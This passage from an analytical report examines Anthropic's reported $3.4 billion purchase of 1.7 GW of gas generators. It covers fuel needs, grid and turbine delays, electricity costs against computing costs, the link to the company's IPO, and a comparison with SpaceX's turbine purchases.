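| G3520K engine | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Assumed heat rate of 8.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| G3520H engine | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Titan 350 turbine | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Titan 130 turbine | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The figures use each machine's full-load heat rate, so a plant that ran many of its generators at part load would burn somewhat more gas. A gas contract for another site gives a similar result. The pipeline company Energy Transfer agreed to deliver 150 million cubic feet a day to the Nexus Hubbard campus. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that this is enough for about 750 MW of piston engines. At that rate, 1,360 MW would need about 272 million cubic feet a day.

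Supplying this much gas to one site takes a large pipeline. In Louisiana, an Energy Transfer subsidiary is building a 13-mile line, 36 inches in diameter, that can carry a billion cubic feet a day to new power plants. Anthropic's generators would need about a quarter of that amount. The pipeline's developers expect approval and construction to take 19 months from the federal application, so if Anthropic's site needs a new pipeline, the generators could arrive before it is finished.

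## Why not wait for the grid or place a new order?

Waiting for the grid or placing a new order would probably have taken longer. Utilities that promise a large data center power in 2027 often push the date back toward 2030, and GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, is taking reservations for delivery in 2031. OnePWR's generators should be available by about autumn 2028. They cost $2,000 per kilowatt, but electricity is only a small part of the cost of AI computing. An extra year of computing could be worth more than the generators cost, if the chips and buildings are ready to use the power.

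### Connecting a large customer to the grid

The developer of a large data center first asks the local utility for a connection, stating how much power the site will need and when. Engineers at the utility and the regional grid operator model the network with the new demand added. If the model shows an overloaded line or transformer, the utility plans an upgrade. The developer then signs an agreement and puts up a financial guarantee, and the utility orders equipment and builds a substation.

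Equipment shortages often delay grid connections. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) describes a typical case in which a utility agrees to supply 500 MW in 2027 but later moves the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers in time. Utilities often face no penalty for such delays, while developers increasingly have to post large guarantees or commit to paying for power whether they use it or not. The data center company Switch arranged a multibillion-dollar credit facility in 2026 to back such obligations.

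The grid also needs enough power plants to serve the new customer. Planners calculate the room for new customers by subtracting the highest expected demand, and a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather, from the capacity they can count on. Ontiveros and colleagues expect this figure to turn negative for the United States as a whole by 2027.

The mid-Atlantic already appears to be short of generating capacity. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid there and in parts of the Midwest, holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to making their plants available in a future year. Its auction for 2027–28 secured about 134,500 MW, about 6,500 MW less than PJM required. A data center drawing 1,360 MW, the average output of Anthropic's generators at an 80% load factor, would widen that gap by about a fifth.

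New power plants will not close the gap quickly. About 57 GW of proposed plants have finished PJM's connection studies, but since 2020 developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects that already had signed agreements. Most of these projects ran into trouble with permits, equipment or financing. In June 2026 federal regulators approved a faster study process for new plants in PJM, which takes about ten months, but it does not speed up turbine deliveries.

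In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT has begun studying large connection requests in batches, the first called Batch Zero. The new rules, which took effect in July 2026, give each site a withdrawal limit, the most power it may take from the grid at any time. A 1,000 MW data center with a limit of 100 MW, for example, could start with 100 MW from the grid and add computers as its own generators come online. A site without generators can connect at full size if it lets ERCOT reduce its demand when power lines are overloaded.

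These options make generators more useful to a Texas data center, though ERCOT does not describe them as a faster way to connect. A company that owns generators can run much more computing with a small grid connection and use that connection as a partial backup.

Waiting times vary within both regions, since a site next to a strong substation may need few upgrades. Ontiveros and colleagues report that on-site plants tend to have requested start dates in 2027 or 2028, while grid connections routinely slip toward 2030. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells forecasts of this market and has long predicted a boom in on-site power, so these dates warrant some caution. The PJM auction result does not depend on SemiAnalysis's forecasts.

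### Requests that may never become data centers

Some projects waiting for a grid connection will never be built. Until recently, a company could request hundreds of megawatts without a customer or a large deposit. Chris Crosby, chief executive of Compass Datacenters, told Heatmap's podcast *Load-Bearing* in November 2026 that there was "no bar to get a queue position for power". Land developers could profit from a request because a site with a place in the queue sells for more.

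Speculative requests slow real projects because utilities have to plan for both. Suppose an area has 1,000 MW of spare capacity and a speculator has already requested 800 MW. A company that is ready to build a 500 MW data center may have to wait for a new power line, even though the existing network could serve it. If the speculator later drops out, engineers may have to repeat their study of the network.

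Crosby estimated that about 80% of requests could not go ahead. He also cited the chief executive of Vistra, a large power company, who said that only 23% of its requests were actionable. The two estimates agree, but neither comes from an audit of the queue, and Crosby competes with the land developers he was criticizing. Grid operators and states have started to demand deposits and proof that projects are real. Crosby suggested that developers should start construction within six months or lose their place.

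Clearing out the speculative requests would help, but it would not produce any new transformers or power plants.

### The wait for new generators

Waiting for the grid partly means waiting for the same factories, because utilities need gas turbines for their new power plants. Ontiveros and colleagues put the lead time for turbines at three to four years, up from about 18 months, and expect the United States to add less than 10 GW of gas-fired capacity in each of 2026 and 2027. The large transformers that connect a plant to the grid also take three to four years.

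The queue for GE Vernova's gas turbines grew quickly. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031. The company expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). That would be 83 GW more than at the start of 2025. Data center operators make up only about a fifth of its roughly 100 gas equipment customers, so they compete with many other buyers.

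Piston engines may be easier to get, because utilities buy fewer of them and manufacturers have expanded production faster. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Its competitor INNIO plans to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030. A year ago, 12 manufacturers had won off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, and now 22 have.

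Demand for Caterpillar's products has grown as well. Its order backlog reached $78 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost double the figure a year earlier, according to *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand* (Owens, 2026). Sales in that quarter were a record $20.7 billion, so the backlog equals a little less than a year of sales at that pace. The wait for large generators could be much longer, because the backlog covers the whole company, including construction and mining machines.

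Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that Anthropic had skipped a "six-year waitlist". That is close to the wait for the largest turbines, since a GE Vernova customer who reserved a 2031 delivery in mid-2026 would wait about five years. The figure is less convincing for Caterpillar, especially if OnePWR ordered piston engines. OnePWR's orders will take about four years from signing to the last delivery, if the reported dates are right. Anthropic still has to wait up to two years for the generators, so it did not avoid the whole wait.

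| Option | Likely date | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OnePWR's generators | By about autumn 2028, some of them earlier | Coverage of the deal |
| New grid connection | About 2029 or 2030 | Ontiveros and colleagues |
| New order for Caterpillar generators | As late as autumn 2030 | Assumes the same wait as OnePWR had |
| New turbine order with a lead time of three to four years | Late 2029 to late 2030 | Ontiveros and colleagues |
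| New large turbine from GE Vernova | 2031 or later | Martucci |

These dates suggest that the purchase saves one to two years in most cases, and more if the alternative is a new large turbine. The saving could be smaller, because four of the five rows give delivery dates and installation takes more time.

### The market for places in the queue

Long waits have made existing orders valuable. Some companies ordered turbines without having a site for them, and others have orders left over from failed projects. Holbrook and colleagues report that one buyer took over a turbine delivery slot at 16% above the order's fixed price, or 46% above it with all costs included. Buyers who take over an order typically get a turbine within about two years instead of five.

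OnePWR's orders may have carried a similar premium. If the $3.4 billion included a 16% markup, about $470 million of it would have paid for earlier delivery. This is only an illustration, because one turbine sale is weak evidence of the price of 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators, and OnePWR's need for money would have weakened its bargaining position.

Other developers have profited without reselling the equipment they ordered early. Joulent, the power development arm of the investment firm Engine No. 1, secured turbines years before it had customers for a project in west Texas. This head start helped it win a deal with Chevron and Microsoft, according to Argus Media's *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026). OnePWR had advertised the same kind of business.

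### Was $2,000 per kilowatt a good price?

Buyers and manufacturers usually negotiate the price of large generators in private, so there is no exact market price to compare with Anthropic's.

A fleet of backup generators costs about $1,000 per kilowatt, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. Anthropic is reportedly paying twice as much, but prime-power generators need to be more durable, and the package includes some installation.

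A complete off-grid power plant costs more than its generators alone. Holbrook and colleagues give a typical price of $5 billion per gigawatt of computing. Such a plant needs about 1.5 GW of generators for each gigawatt of computing, so this is about $3,300 per kilowatt of generators. At that price, a plant for the 1.13 GW of computing that Anthropic's generators could support would cost about $5.7 billion. The reported purchase would cover 60% of this, leaving about $2.3 billion for batteries, electrical equipment, the gas connection and the remaining construction.

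GE Vernova expects its average gas turbine price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) links the increase to customers reserving factory slots years ahead. Caterpillar's prices may have risen by a different amount, but OnePWR reportedly ordered before they went up. Anthropic could therefore have paid OnePWR a premium over its original price and still spent no more than it would have on a new order.

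A combined-cycle plant would have used less fuel, because it uses the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. A modern plant needs about 6.5 million Btu per MWh, compared with the 8.5 million assumed for Anthropic's generators. With gas at $4 per million Btu, that would save $8 per MWh, or about $95 million a year at 80% output. But Ontiveros and colleagues report that these plants can take four to six years to plan and build.

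Simple gas turbines, which do not reuse their exhaust heat, are quicker to install than combined-cycle plants. But they would have burned more fuel than piston engines, and Anthropic would have had to join the queue for them.

### What would the electricity cost?

To estimate the cost of electricity, the purchase price has to be spread over the generators' life. With a 10% annual return over 15 years, each dollar of investment requires a payment of about 13 cents a year:

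$2,000 × 0.1315 = $263 per kilowatt a year

At a load factor of 80%, each kilowatt of capacity produces 7.0 MWh a year, and the payment comes to $38 per MWh. At 60%, it produces 5.3 MWh, and the payment comes to $50.

At an assumed price of $4 per million Btu for gas delivered to the site, fuel would cost $34 per MWh. The table also includes an assumed $15 per MWh for maintenance and staff.

| Cost per MWh | 80% load factor | 60% load factor |
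| --- | --- | --- |
| Generators and the included installation work | $38 | $50 |
| Fuel | $34 | $34 |
| Maintenance and staff | $15 | $15 |
| Total | $87 | $99 |
| Total for a year | $1.03 billion | $0.88 billion |

Anthropic might be able to borrow at less than 10%. Meta recently sold $12.55 billion of bonds for a data center project in west Texas at 7.5% interest, according to the newsletter article *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. At that rate, the equipment cost would fall to $32 per MWh at 80% output and $43 at 60%. But 10% is a reasonable assumption for a younger company that would pay for part of the project with shareholders' money.

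The table leaves out the cost of the rest of the power plant. At the full price of $5 billion per gigawatt of computing and 80% output, the equipment would cost about $63 per MWh, and the total would be about $112 per MWh.

### Electricity against the cost of computing

Anthropic's contract with Nscale, a London data center company, shows roughly how much computing costs. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $45 billion over six years for about 460 MW of capacity in West Virginia. ServerNews puts the price at $44.6 billion, based on Anthropic's prospectus. The computers will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which Nscale expects to start bringing online in late 2027.

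$45 billion ÷ 6 years ÷ 0.46 GW = $16.3 billion per gigawatt a year

Power from the OnePWR generators would cost about $0.9 billion a year per gigawatt of computing. The Nscale price is 18 times that. If the 460 MW includes cooling and other overhead, the comparison should use the site's total power, and the ratio rises to about 22. If the power cost is that of a complete off-grid plant, the ratio falls to 14.

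The comparison is rough because Nscale's price may already include electricity and reflects one contract for one type of chip. An earlier SemiAnalysis article estimated that AI cloud companies earn $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year, which would still be more than ten times the generators' power bill.

Most of the difference comes from the chips. Nscale's full 1.35 GW campus, including an on-site power plant, would cost about $71 billion, according to planning documents. The chips account for $47 billion of that, or about $35 billion per gigawatt.

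### What is an earlier start worth?

At Nscale's price, 1.13 GW of computing would cost about $18.5 billion a year. By starting a year earlier, Anthropic would gain what that year's computing is worth to it, minus what it costs. That gain would be less than the full $18.5 billion because Anthropic would also have to pay for the chips and buildings during the extra year.

If the computing were worth 20% more than its cost, an extra year would be worth $3.7 billion, slightly more than Anthropic reportedly paid for the generators. A margin of this size is plausible, since Anthropic's accounts show that its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice its computing expense. But the next gigawatt may earn less than the average, and Anthropic has other expenses, such as salaries. It also uses some of its computing to train models that bring in no revenue until later.

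Holbrook and colleagues go much further, estimating that a gigawatt serving paying customers can bring in $100 billion a year, enough to repay the cost of its power plant in about 20 days. That is too high as an average for Anthropic, whose second-quarter revenue works out to about $46 billion a year. Even if Anthropic had only 1.75 GW running then, half the 3.5 GW it expected to exceed during 2026, it would have earned $27 billion a year per gigawatt.

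The argument for speed holds even with a lower estimate. Anthropic would have had to buy electricity anyway, so the cost of starting early is the difference in cost between its own power and the alternative. If grid electricity cost $60 per MWh, power from the generators would cost $27 more per MWh, or about $320 million more a year at 80% output. Over five years this comes to $1.6 billion, about 9% of the price of one year's computing.

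### What if gas becomes expensive?

A gas price increase of $1 per million Btu would add $8.50 to the cost of a megawatt-hour, or about $100 million a year at 80% output. The table shows the effect of different gas prices under the same assumptions.

| Gas price per million Btu | Electricity cost per MWh | Cost in a year | Share of Nscale's price per gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 | $78 | $0.93 billion | 5% |
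| $4 | $87 | $1.03 billion | 6% |
| $6 | $104 | $1.23 billion | 7% |
| $12 | $155 | $1.84 billion | 10% |

Even if gas tripled in price, electricity would cost only about a tenth as much as the computing. Anthropic bears the fuel costs at some of its planned sites, so a high gas price would still hurt its profits, particularly if its competitors had cheaper power. But it probably wouldn't make the company regret starting early.

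A gas shortage would do more damage than high gas prices, because 1.13 GW of computing costs about $51 million a day at Nscale's price, whether or not the chips have power. A late pipeline could therefore cancel out the benefit of getting the generators early.

### What if the generators sit idle?

If the site opened a year late, Anthropic would have $3.4 billion tied up in idle generators. At a 10% annual cost of capital, the delay would cost $340 million, plus storage and any maintenance.

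Idle chips would be a bigger problem than idle generators. At the Nscale campus's cost per gigawatt, the chips for 1.13 GW would cost about $39 billion, and a year's delay would cost $3.9 billion at the same 10% rate. The chips would also lose value as newer ones came out. A company that can't get both to arrive at the same time should therefore prefer to get the generators first.

Anthropic could also sell generators it did not need, but it might not get its money back. Buyers pay a premium for an early place in the queue because generators are scarce, and manufacturers are adding capacity to end the shortage. In June 2026 Ontiveros and colleagues reported that many more turbines were becoming available on the secondary market, and warned that turbine orders could be near a temporary peak. Buyers have placed firm orders for 75 GW of on-site generating equipment for AI, according to Holbrook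 and colleagues, but only about 3 GW of computing will be running on such power by the end of 2026. If many of the planned sites fail, their owners could try to sell their generators at the same time.

### What if the grid connection arrives later?

Many companies use on-site power until the utility can connect them, then keep the generators as backup or move them elsewhere. If Anthropic did this, it would have fewer years to recover the purchase price.

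In a pessimistic case, the generators would run as the main supply for only five years and then have no resale value. The annual payment on the equipment would double to $528 per kilowatt, and electricity would cost about $124 per MWh at 80% output. That is expensive for electricity, but it is only about 8% of Nscale's price for the computing.

The generators would probably keep some value, because they could serve as backup, move to another site, or continue running in Texas if the withdrawal limit did not cover the whole data center. But Ontiveros and colleagues point out that backup generators have become less important to some AI companies. Several of Meta's AI data centers have none, because the company accepts more interruptions than data center operators used to.

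### What if chips or buildings are the real bottleneck?

Early generators are only useful if the rest of the data center is ready, but power is clearly one of Anthropic's constraints. EconoTimes reports that the company's November 2 filing lists access to power as something that can limit its expansion. Anthropic has also agreed to buy up to 2 GW of AI chips from AMD, which the companies plan to have running in 2027. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that the companies had not yet decided which data centers would house the chips, so Anthropic appears to have agreed to buy them before finding a site with power.

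Other projects have problems that more generators would not solve. Nscale still has to raise money to buy the Nvidia chips for its contract with Anthropic, according to ServerNews. Lambda, another supplier, depends on getting the lease for its site on time. Anthropic could, however, move its own generators to whichever of its sites was ready first.

A shortage of workers could also delay a site. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the United States will be short of 288,000 data center construction workers in 2027. Electricians do about 30% of the work on these sites, and installing piston engines also requires many electricians. Building the power plant could therefore take workers away from the data center it is meant to supply.

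Transformers, switchgear and control systems could also be in short supply. Holbrook and colleagues argue that this equipment is increasingly the bottleneck for projects, because data centers use much of it in their own electrical systems. Anthropic may have to wait for it too, since OnePWR had advertised such equipment for only part of the 1.7 GW.

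## What does the purchase have to do with Anthropic's stock market listing?

Anthropic probably did not buy the generators because of its initial public offering (IPO). It had about $131 billion before the share sale, so it did not need the proceeds to pay for them. It has also never publicly confirmed the purchase, which it probably would have done if it wanted to impress investors. Its need for more computing better explains both the purchase and the IPO. The generators would give Anthropic some of the "autonomy" that Fortune described, because it could run them without waiting for a utility. But they would support only about 7% of the computing it plans to have in 2028, and they would still need gas, permits and a site.

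### Where the two claims come from

The headline of Hong's Fortune article describes the deal as a way "to secure AI autonomy ahead of planned IPO". Ishtiaque (2026), in *Anthropic Secures $3.4B Gas Power Deal to Fuel AI Data Centers*, reported the purchase alongside a drop in the company's expected valuation to $1.2 trillion. Neither headline states that the IPO led to the purchase. "Ahead of" describes only the timing, and almost everything Anthropic did that autumn also came before the planned IPO.

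Hong also misdates the S-1, the registration statement for the IPO, to September, which makes the two events look closer than they were. The filing is dated October 26, and Anthropic (2026) announced it that day.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 1 | Anthropic submits a confidential draft of its S-1 |
| Late September | Anthropic agrees to take over OnePWR's orders, according to the Financial Times (FT) |
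| October 26 | Anthropic files the public S-1 |
| November 2 | First amendment, with third-quarter results |
| November 8 | The FT reports the generator purchase |
| By November 10 | Second amendment |
| November 18 | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) clears the offering, and Anthropic sets the price |
| November 19 | Trading begins on the Nasdaq |

### The share sale

In early November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for a total of about $58 billion to $64 billion. It ultimately offered 980 million shares at $83, above the planned price range (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The total was $81.3 billion, about a quarter more than the highest amount originally planned. This broke the IPO record of about $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June.

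Anthropic also gave the banks that sold the shares a 30-day option to buy another 147 million. At the IPO price, those would bring in a further $12.2 billion.

The shares opened at $111.50 and briefly reached $114.99, according to CBS News. They closed the first day at about $97, up 17%, Dittman (2026) reports in *Dow Drops 1,100 Points as Anthropic Pops 17%*. On December 4 the price hit a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within minutes, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. That was still 38% above the IPO price.

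None of these movements shows what investors think of the generators, because the FT reported the purchase 11 days before trading began, when Anthropic had no public share price.

### Did the IPO pay for the generators?

Anthropic expected to complete the share sale on November 20, almost two months after the reported agreement with OnePWR. It could have paid for the generators without the proceeds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The generators would cost 2.6% of what remained, and Anthropic may be able to spread the payments over two years as the machines arrive.

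The IPO matters much more to Anthropic's overall spending than to this purchase. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026), the company has "ample cash for now" but would spend it quickly. It also had $6.2 billion of debt.

Early articles about the S-1 gave different totals for Anthropic's future spending because they counted different contracts. Forlini put commitments for computing and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted as much as $750 billion by including deals to lease chips. The November amendments gave a higher total and broke it down by date.

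| Commitments | November 2 amendment | Second amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | $895.4 billion | $900.9 billion |
| Spending expected by the end of 2030 | $447.5 billion | $451.6 billion |
| Due within 12 months of September 30, 2026 | $69.8 billion | $70.7 billion |

The first column comes from EconoTimes and the second from Hong, who describes his middle figure as spending "before 2030". He probably means EconoTimes' cutoff of December 31, 2030, because the two middle figures are so close. Most of the remaining commitments run through 2045.

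It is unclear whether these totals include the generators. EconoTimes found that the November 2 amendment doesn't name OnePWR or say whether Anthropic counted its orders, and nobody has reported that the second amendment does. The $5.5 billion increase in the total between the two amendments is poor evidence that Anthropic added the generators, even though it is enough to cover a $3.4 billion purchase. If Anthropic signed the agreement in late September, the first total should already have included them.

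In either case, the purchase is small next to the company's other plans.

| Anthropic's finances | Amount | Generator purchase in comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total commitments | $900.9 billion | 0.4% |
| Leases signed by June 30 that had not started | $321.4 billion | 1.1% |
| Cash before the IPO | $131 billion | 2.6% |
| Anthropic's IPO proceeds, before fees | $79.4 billion | 4.3% |
| Commitments due within 12 months | $70.7 billion | 4.8% |
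| Spending on property and equipment, first half of 2026 | $0.48 billion | 7 times as much |

The lease and equipment figures come from Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. The last row shows why the purchase is unusual despite its small share of the total. Anthropic rents its chips, buildings and power, and the generators would cost about seven times the $482 million it spent in six months on things it would own.

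### Did Anthropic want to impress investors?

The purchase and the listing could plausibly be connected. A company that sells AI services needs computing power to grow, and investors wanted to know whether Anthropic's data centers would open on time. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst hoped the S-1 would show how much of the capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under construction, when it would have power, and what delays would cost. With generators arriving by autumn 2028, Anthropic could have given a good answer to part of that.

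But Anthropic did not give this answer in public. It declined to comment on the FT's report, and its name did not appear in the bankers' notice about the sale. It met some large investors in San Francisco in October and may have discussed the generators with them privately, but nobody has reported that it did.

Anthropic's omission of the purchase from the filing is weaker evidence. US securities law requires a company to disclose information that a reasonable investor would consider important, and Anthropic's lawyers could have decided that a contract worth 0.4% of the company's commitments did not qualify. Anthropic might therefore have left out the purchase even if it had hoped to benefit from the news.

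The timing does not show a link either. Anthropic was preparing to go public from at least June to November, and it signed many other contracts in that period. Forlini reports deals with SpaceX between May and October for up to $120.5 billion of computing. Those deals also came "ahead of the IPO", or at least while Anthropic was preparing for it. OnePWR's need for money is another reason for the September date, unrelated to Anthropic's listing.

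The IPO may have affected when the purchase became public. Reporters were examining Anthropic's contracts in early November, and investors, bankers and lawyers had reason to discuss them. This is a guess, because the FT's source has not explained the timing.

The wish to open data centers sooner explains the purchase more convincingly than the IPO does. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* reports that Anthropic was pressing its partners to finish $530 billion of leased data centers sooner, because each server could be very profitable. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which summarizes that article, puts the gain from opening a month early at $1.3 billion and describes the effort as a sprint "ahead of its mega-AI IPO". But most of the planned capacity would open in 2027 and 2028, long after the shares began trading, and opening early would have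 been worth as much to a private company.

Anthropic's accounts also show that it was short of computing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, when its revenue was $17.0 billion. It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Spending that much on temporary capacity gave Anthropic a good reason to spend $3.4 billion on generators that could last 15 years or more.

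This shortage indirectly connects the purchase to the IPO. Anthropic needed power for new data centers and money to fill them with chips. It would probably have wanted the generators even if it had stayed private.

### Why Anthropic Direct secures buildings before chips

Anthropic Direct separates the lease for a data center from the lease for the chips inside it. According to the S-1, data centers have "longer lead times but represent a smaller fraction of total compute costs". Anthropic can therefore reserve a building early and choose its AI chips later, when it knows more about what it needs.

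According to 22V Research (2026), which writes for investors, recent contracts for finished computing with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips cost about $16 million per megawatt a year, compared with about $2 million for a "powered shell", a building with electricity but no chips.

Suppose Anthropic expects to need 1,000 MW of computing in 2028. Renting finished computing in 2026 would commit it to $16 billion a year. Leasing only the building would commit it to $2 billion a year and let it decide on the chips in 2027. By then it may have found a better chip, or learned that its customers need less computing than it expected.

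Waiting is valuable because Anthropic's customers can cut their spending more easily than Anthropic can cut its own. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, as Kahn reports, and many can cut back or cancel at short notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future payments. Anthropic would still owe much of the money it has promised its suppliers if demand fell.

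Waiting is also risky, because the chips could be scarce or more expensive when Anthropic orders them, which would leave it paying rent on an empty building.

Buying generators applies the same reasoning to electricity. Spread over 15 years at a 10% return, $3.4 billion is about $447 million a year, or $0.4 million for each megawatt of computing the generators could support. That is a fortieth of the price of finished computing, for equipment that can take up to four years to arrive. Generators also work with any brand of chip, so Anthropic would not have to predict which brand it will want in 2028.

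The program could also reduce Anthropic's reliance on its competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply it with computing, invest in it and buy its services, but they also sell their own AI. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned in the S-1 that these companies could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from what it orders. Anthropic expects Anthropic Direct to make up a growing share of its computing and to bring long-term economic advantages. 22V Research expects profit margins to rise if Anthropic leases powered buildings directly, but this is an investor's forecast and does not explain why the company bought generators.

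Forlini puts the payments under Anthropic's existing Direct commitments at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, compared with $3.4 billion for the generators. The partners in those agreements are supposed to provide the power, so Anthropic may have bought the generators for a site where no partner could get electricity soon enough. It could also supply them to a landlord in exchange for lower rent, though nobody has reported such an arrangement.

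### Warnings about power and gas in the S-1

Anthropic warned investors in the S-1's risk factors about several problems with electricity and gas. Owning generators would reduce some of these risks and increase others.

| Risk | Effect of owning the generators |
| --- | --- |
| Limited access to electricity could slow expansion, and new power sources and grid connections can take years | Lower at any site that gets the generators |
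| Transformers, turbines, generators and substations can take years to buy, and tariffs and limited production raise their prices | Lower for generators, unchanged for other equipment |
| Natural gas prices could swing | Higher, unless Anthropic would have paid for the fuel anyway |
| Data centers could compete for the same gas and pipeline capacity | Higher |
| Only some jurisdictions allow on-site power | Higher, because Anthropic needs a site where it can use the equipment |

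The electricity warning comes from EconoTimes' summary of the November 2 amendment, and the other warnings come from Hong's article. Anthropic's own purchase would add to the competition for gas.

These warnings are good evidence of the problems Anthropic faces but weak evidence of what it has done about them. Companies write risk factors broadly, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A company with no generators could have published the same warnings about turbines and pipelines.

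Anthropic's warning to investors that generators could take years to obtain helps explain the purchase. The company gave the warning about a month after it had reportedly found 1.7 GW of generators.

### How much autonomy would the generators provide?

Fortune's "autonomy" could mean independence from the electric grid or from the companies that supply Anthropic's computing. S&P Global (2026) uses the first meaning, defining "energy autonomy" as a strategy in which data centers have their own reliable power, free of the grid's constraints. Hong's article covers both meanings, since its section on autonomy is largely about Anthropic Direct.

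The generators would help most with grid delays, because Anthropic could open a site before the utility connected it. Anthropic would also rely less on power developers. OnePWR had trouble paying for its equipment, which could have delayed Anthropic's supply under the original plan to buy electricity.

Anthropic could also move the generators between sites, which it could not easily do with a contract for electricity from a particular plant.

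But this would apply to only a small part of the company's computing. Parekh puts its planned capacity at 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. The generators could support about 1.1 GW after allowing for spare units and cooling. That is about 7% of the 2028 total and roughly a fifth of what Anthropic plans to add that year. Anthropic would still need utilities, landlords or cloud companies to power the rest.

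Anthropic would depend on a continuous supply of gas even if it generated its own power. Compute Heat Rate's *Why Behind The Meter Data Centers Won’t Save Us* argues that on-site generation moves a data center's demand from the electricity market to the gas market without removing its effect on prices. Anthropic would likewise still be exposed to energy prices, but through the gas market. An off-grid site with a single pipeline could have a less secure power supply than one on the public grid.

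Permits would limit where the plant could be built, because regulators decide how much its engines may emit and whether it can run behind the meter. Caterpillar or another specialist would also have to supply parts and service for many years.

Anthropic does not own most of the buildings it uses or their land. Macquarie, an Australian financial group, announced a data center venture in which its funds and GIC will own the sites and provide most of the equity, with Anthropic as the main tenant. Anthropic has also signed a 20-year lease for about 401 MW at a Kentucky campus owned by the data center company TeraWulf, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic would need a landlord's agreement to install generators on the landlord's property, and perhaps to remove them later.

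The generators would do even less to reduce Anthropic's dependence on its computing suppliers. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud computing, and Kahn attributes at least $389.9 billion of that to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX's AI business and Microsoft. SpaceX is a competitor, and either company can end their original contract with 90 days' notice. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under that contract, so the generators cost less than three months of those payments.

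Some investors define "independence" loosely enough to include renting chips from a rival. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) raised the company's score for "compute independence" from 5.0 to 8.0 after the SpaceX contract became public, because a fixed price was easier to analyze than a changing one. Generators offer a more practical kind of independence, since Anthropic would still have a power plant it owned if SpaceX withdrew its chips.

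Anthropic would still need chips to use the electricity. Cape Fear Advisors describes a separate financing company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. Anthropic therefore relies on other technology companies both to make its chips and to help finance them.

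## Is it the largest power equipment purchase by an AI company?

Anthropic's purchase is probably the largest by price, if "AI company" means one that develops its own models. The next largest known purchase is SpaceX's April 2026 agreement to buy about $2.0 billion of gas turbines for its AI data centers. Anthropic's purchase is probably not the largest by capacity, since SpaceX's xAI unit appears to have ordered 2.66 GW of turbines in one contract, compared with Anthropic's 1.7 GW. Several larger gas projects serve OpenAI, Meta and Oracle, but most of them belong to utilities, landlords or power companies.

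### What the claim covers

The Financial Times (FT) described the deal as the biggest known single purchase of power equipment by an AI company, according to Stan. That comparison excludes private contracts, deals with undisclosed prices, and a company's total spending across several deals. It also excludes acquisitions of energy developers, contracts for electricity, and purchases by utilities, landlords and power developers, since they are not AI companies.

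Accounts of the claim differ on which companies it covers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic斥资34亿美元采购1.7GW燃气发电设备保障数据中心供电* (2026), a Chinese news report, refers to an "AI lab", which would normally mean a developer of AI models such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The term "AI company" could also include businesses that only rent out computing.

### SpaceX's turbines

SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026 and runs the Colossus data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, largely on gas turbines. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended registration statement from June 2026, discloses two sets of turbine purchases. On April 30, SpaceX agreed to pay about $2.0 billion for mobile turbines and related equipment, and it expected the deal to close in May. The seller agreed to support the turbines' operation afterward. In the first three months of the year, SpaceX had agreed to buy additional turbines for $925 million through 2029. The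 notes to its accounts give no capacity for either purchase.

Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines* adds SpaceX's two figures together. The exact total is $2.925 billion, 14% less than Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay in one deal. SpaceX's figures are better established because they come from the company's own filing, while the Anthropic figure comes from an unnamed source.

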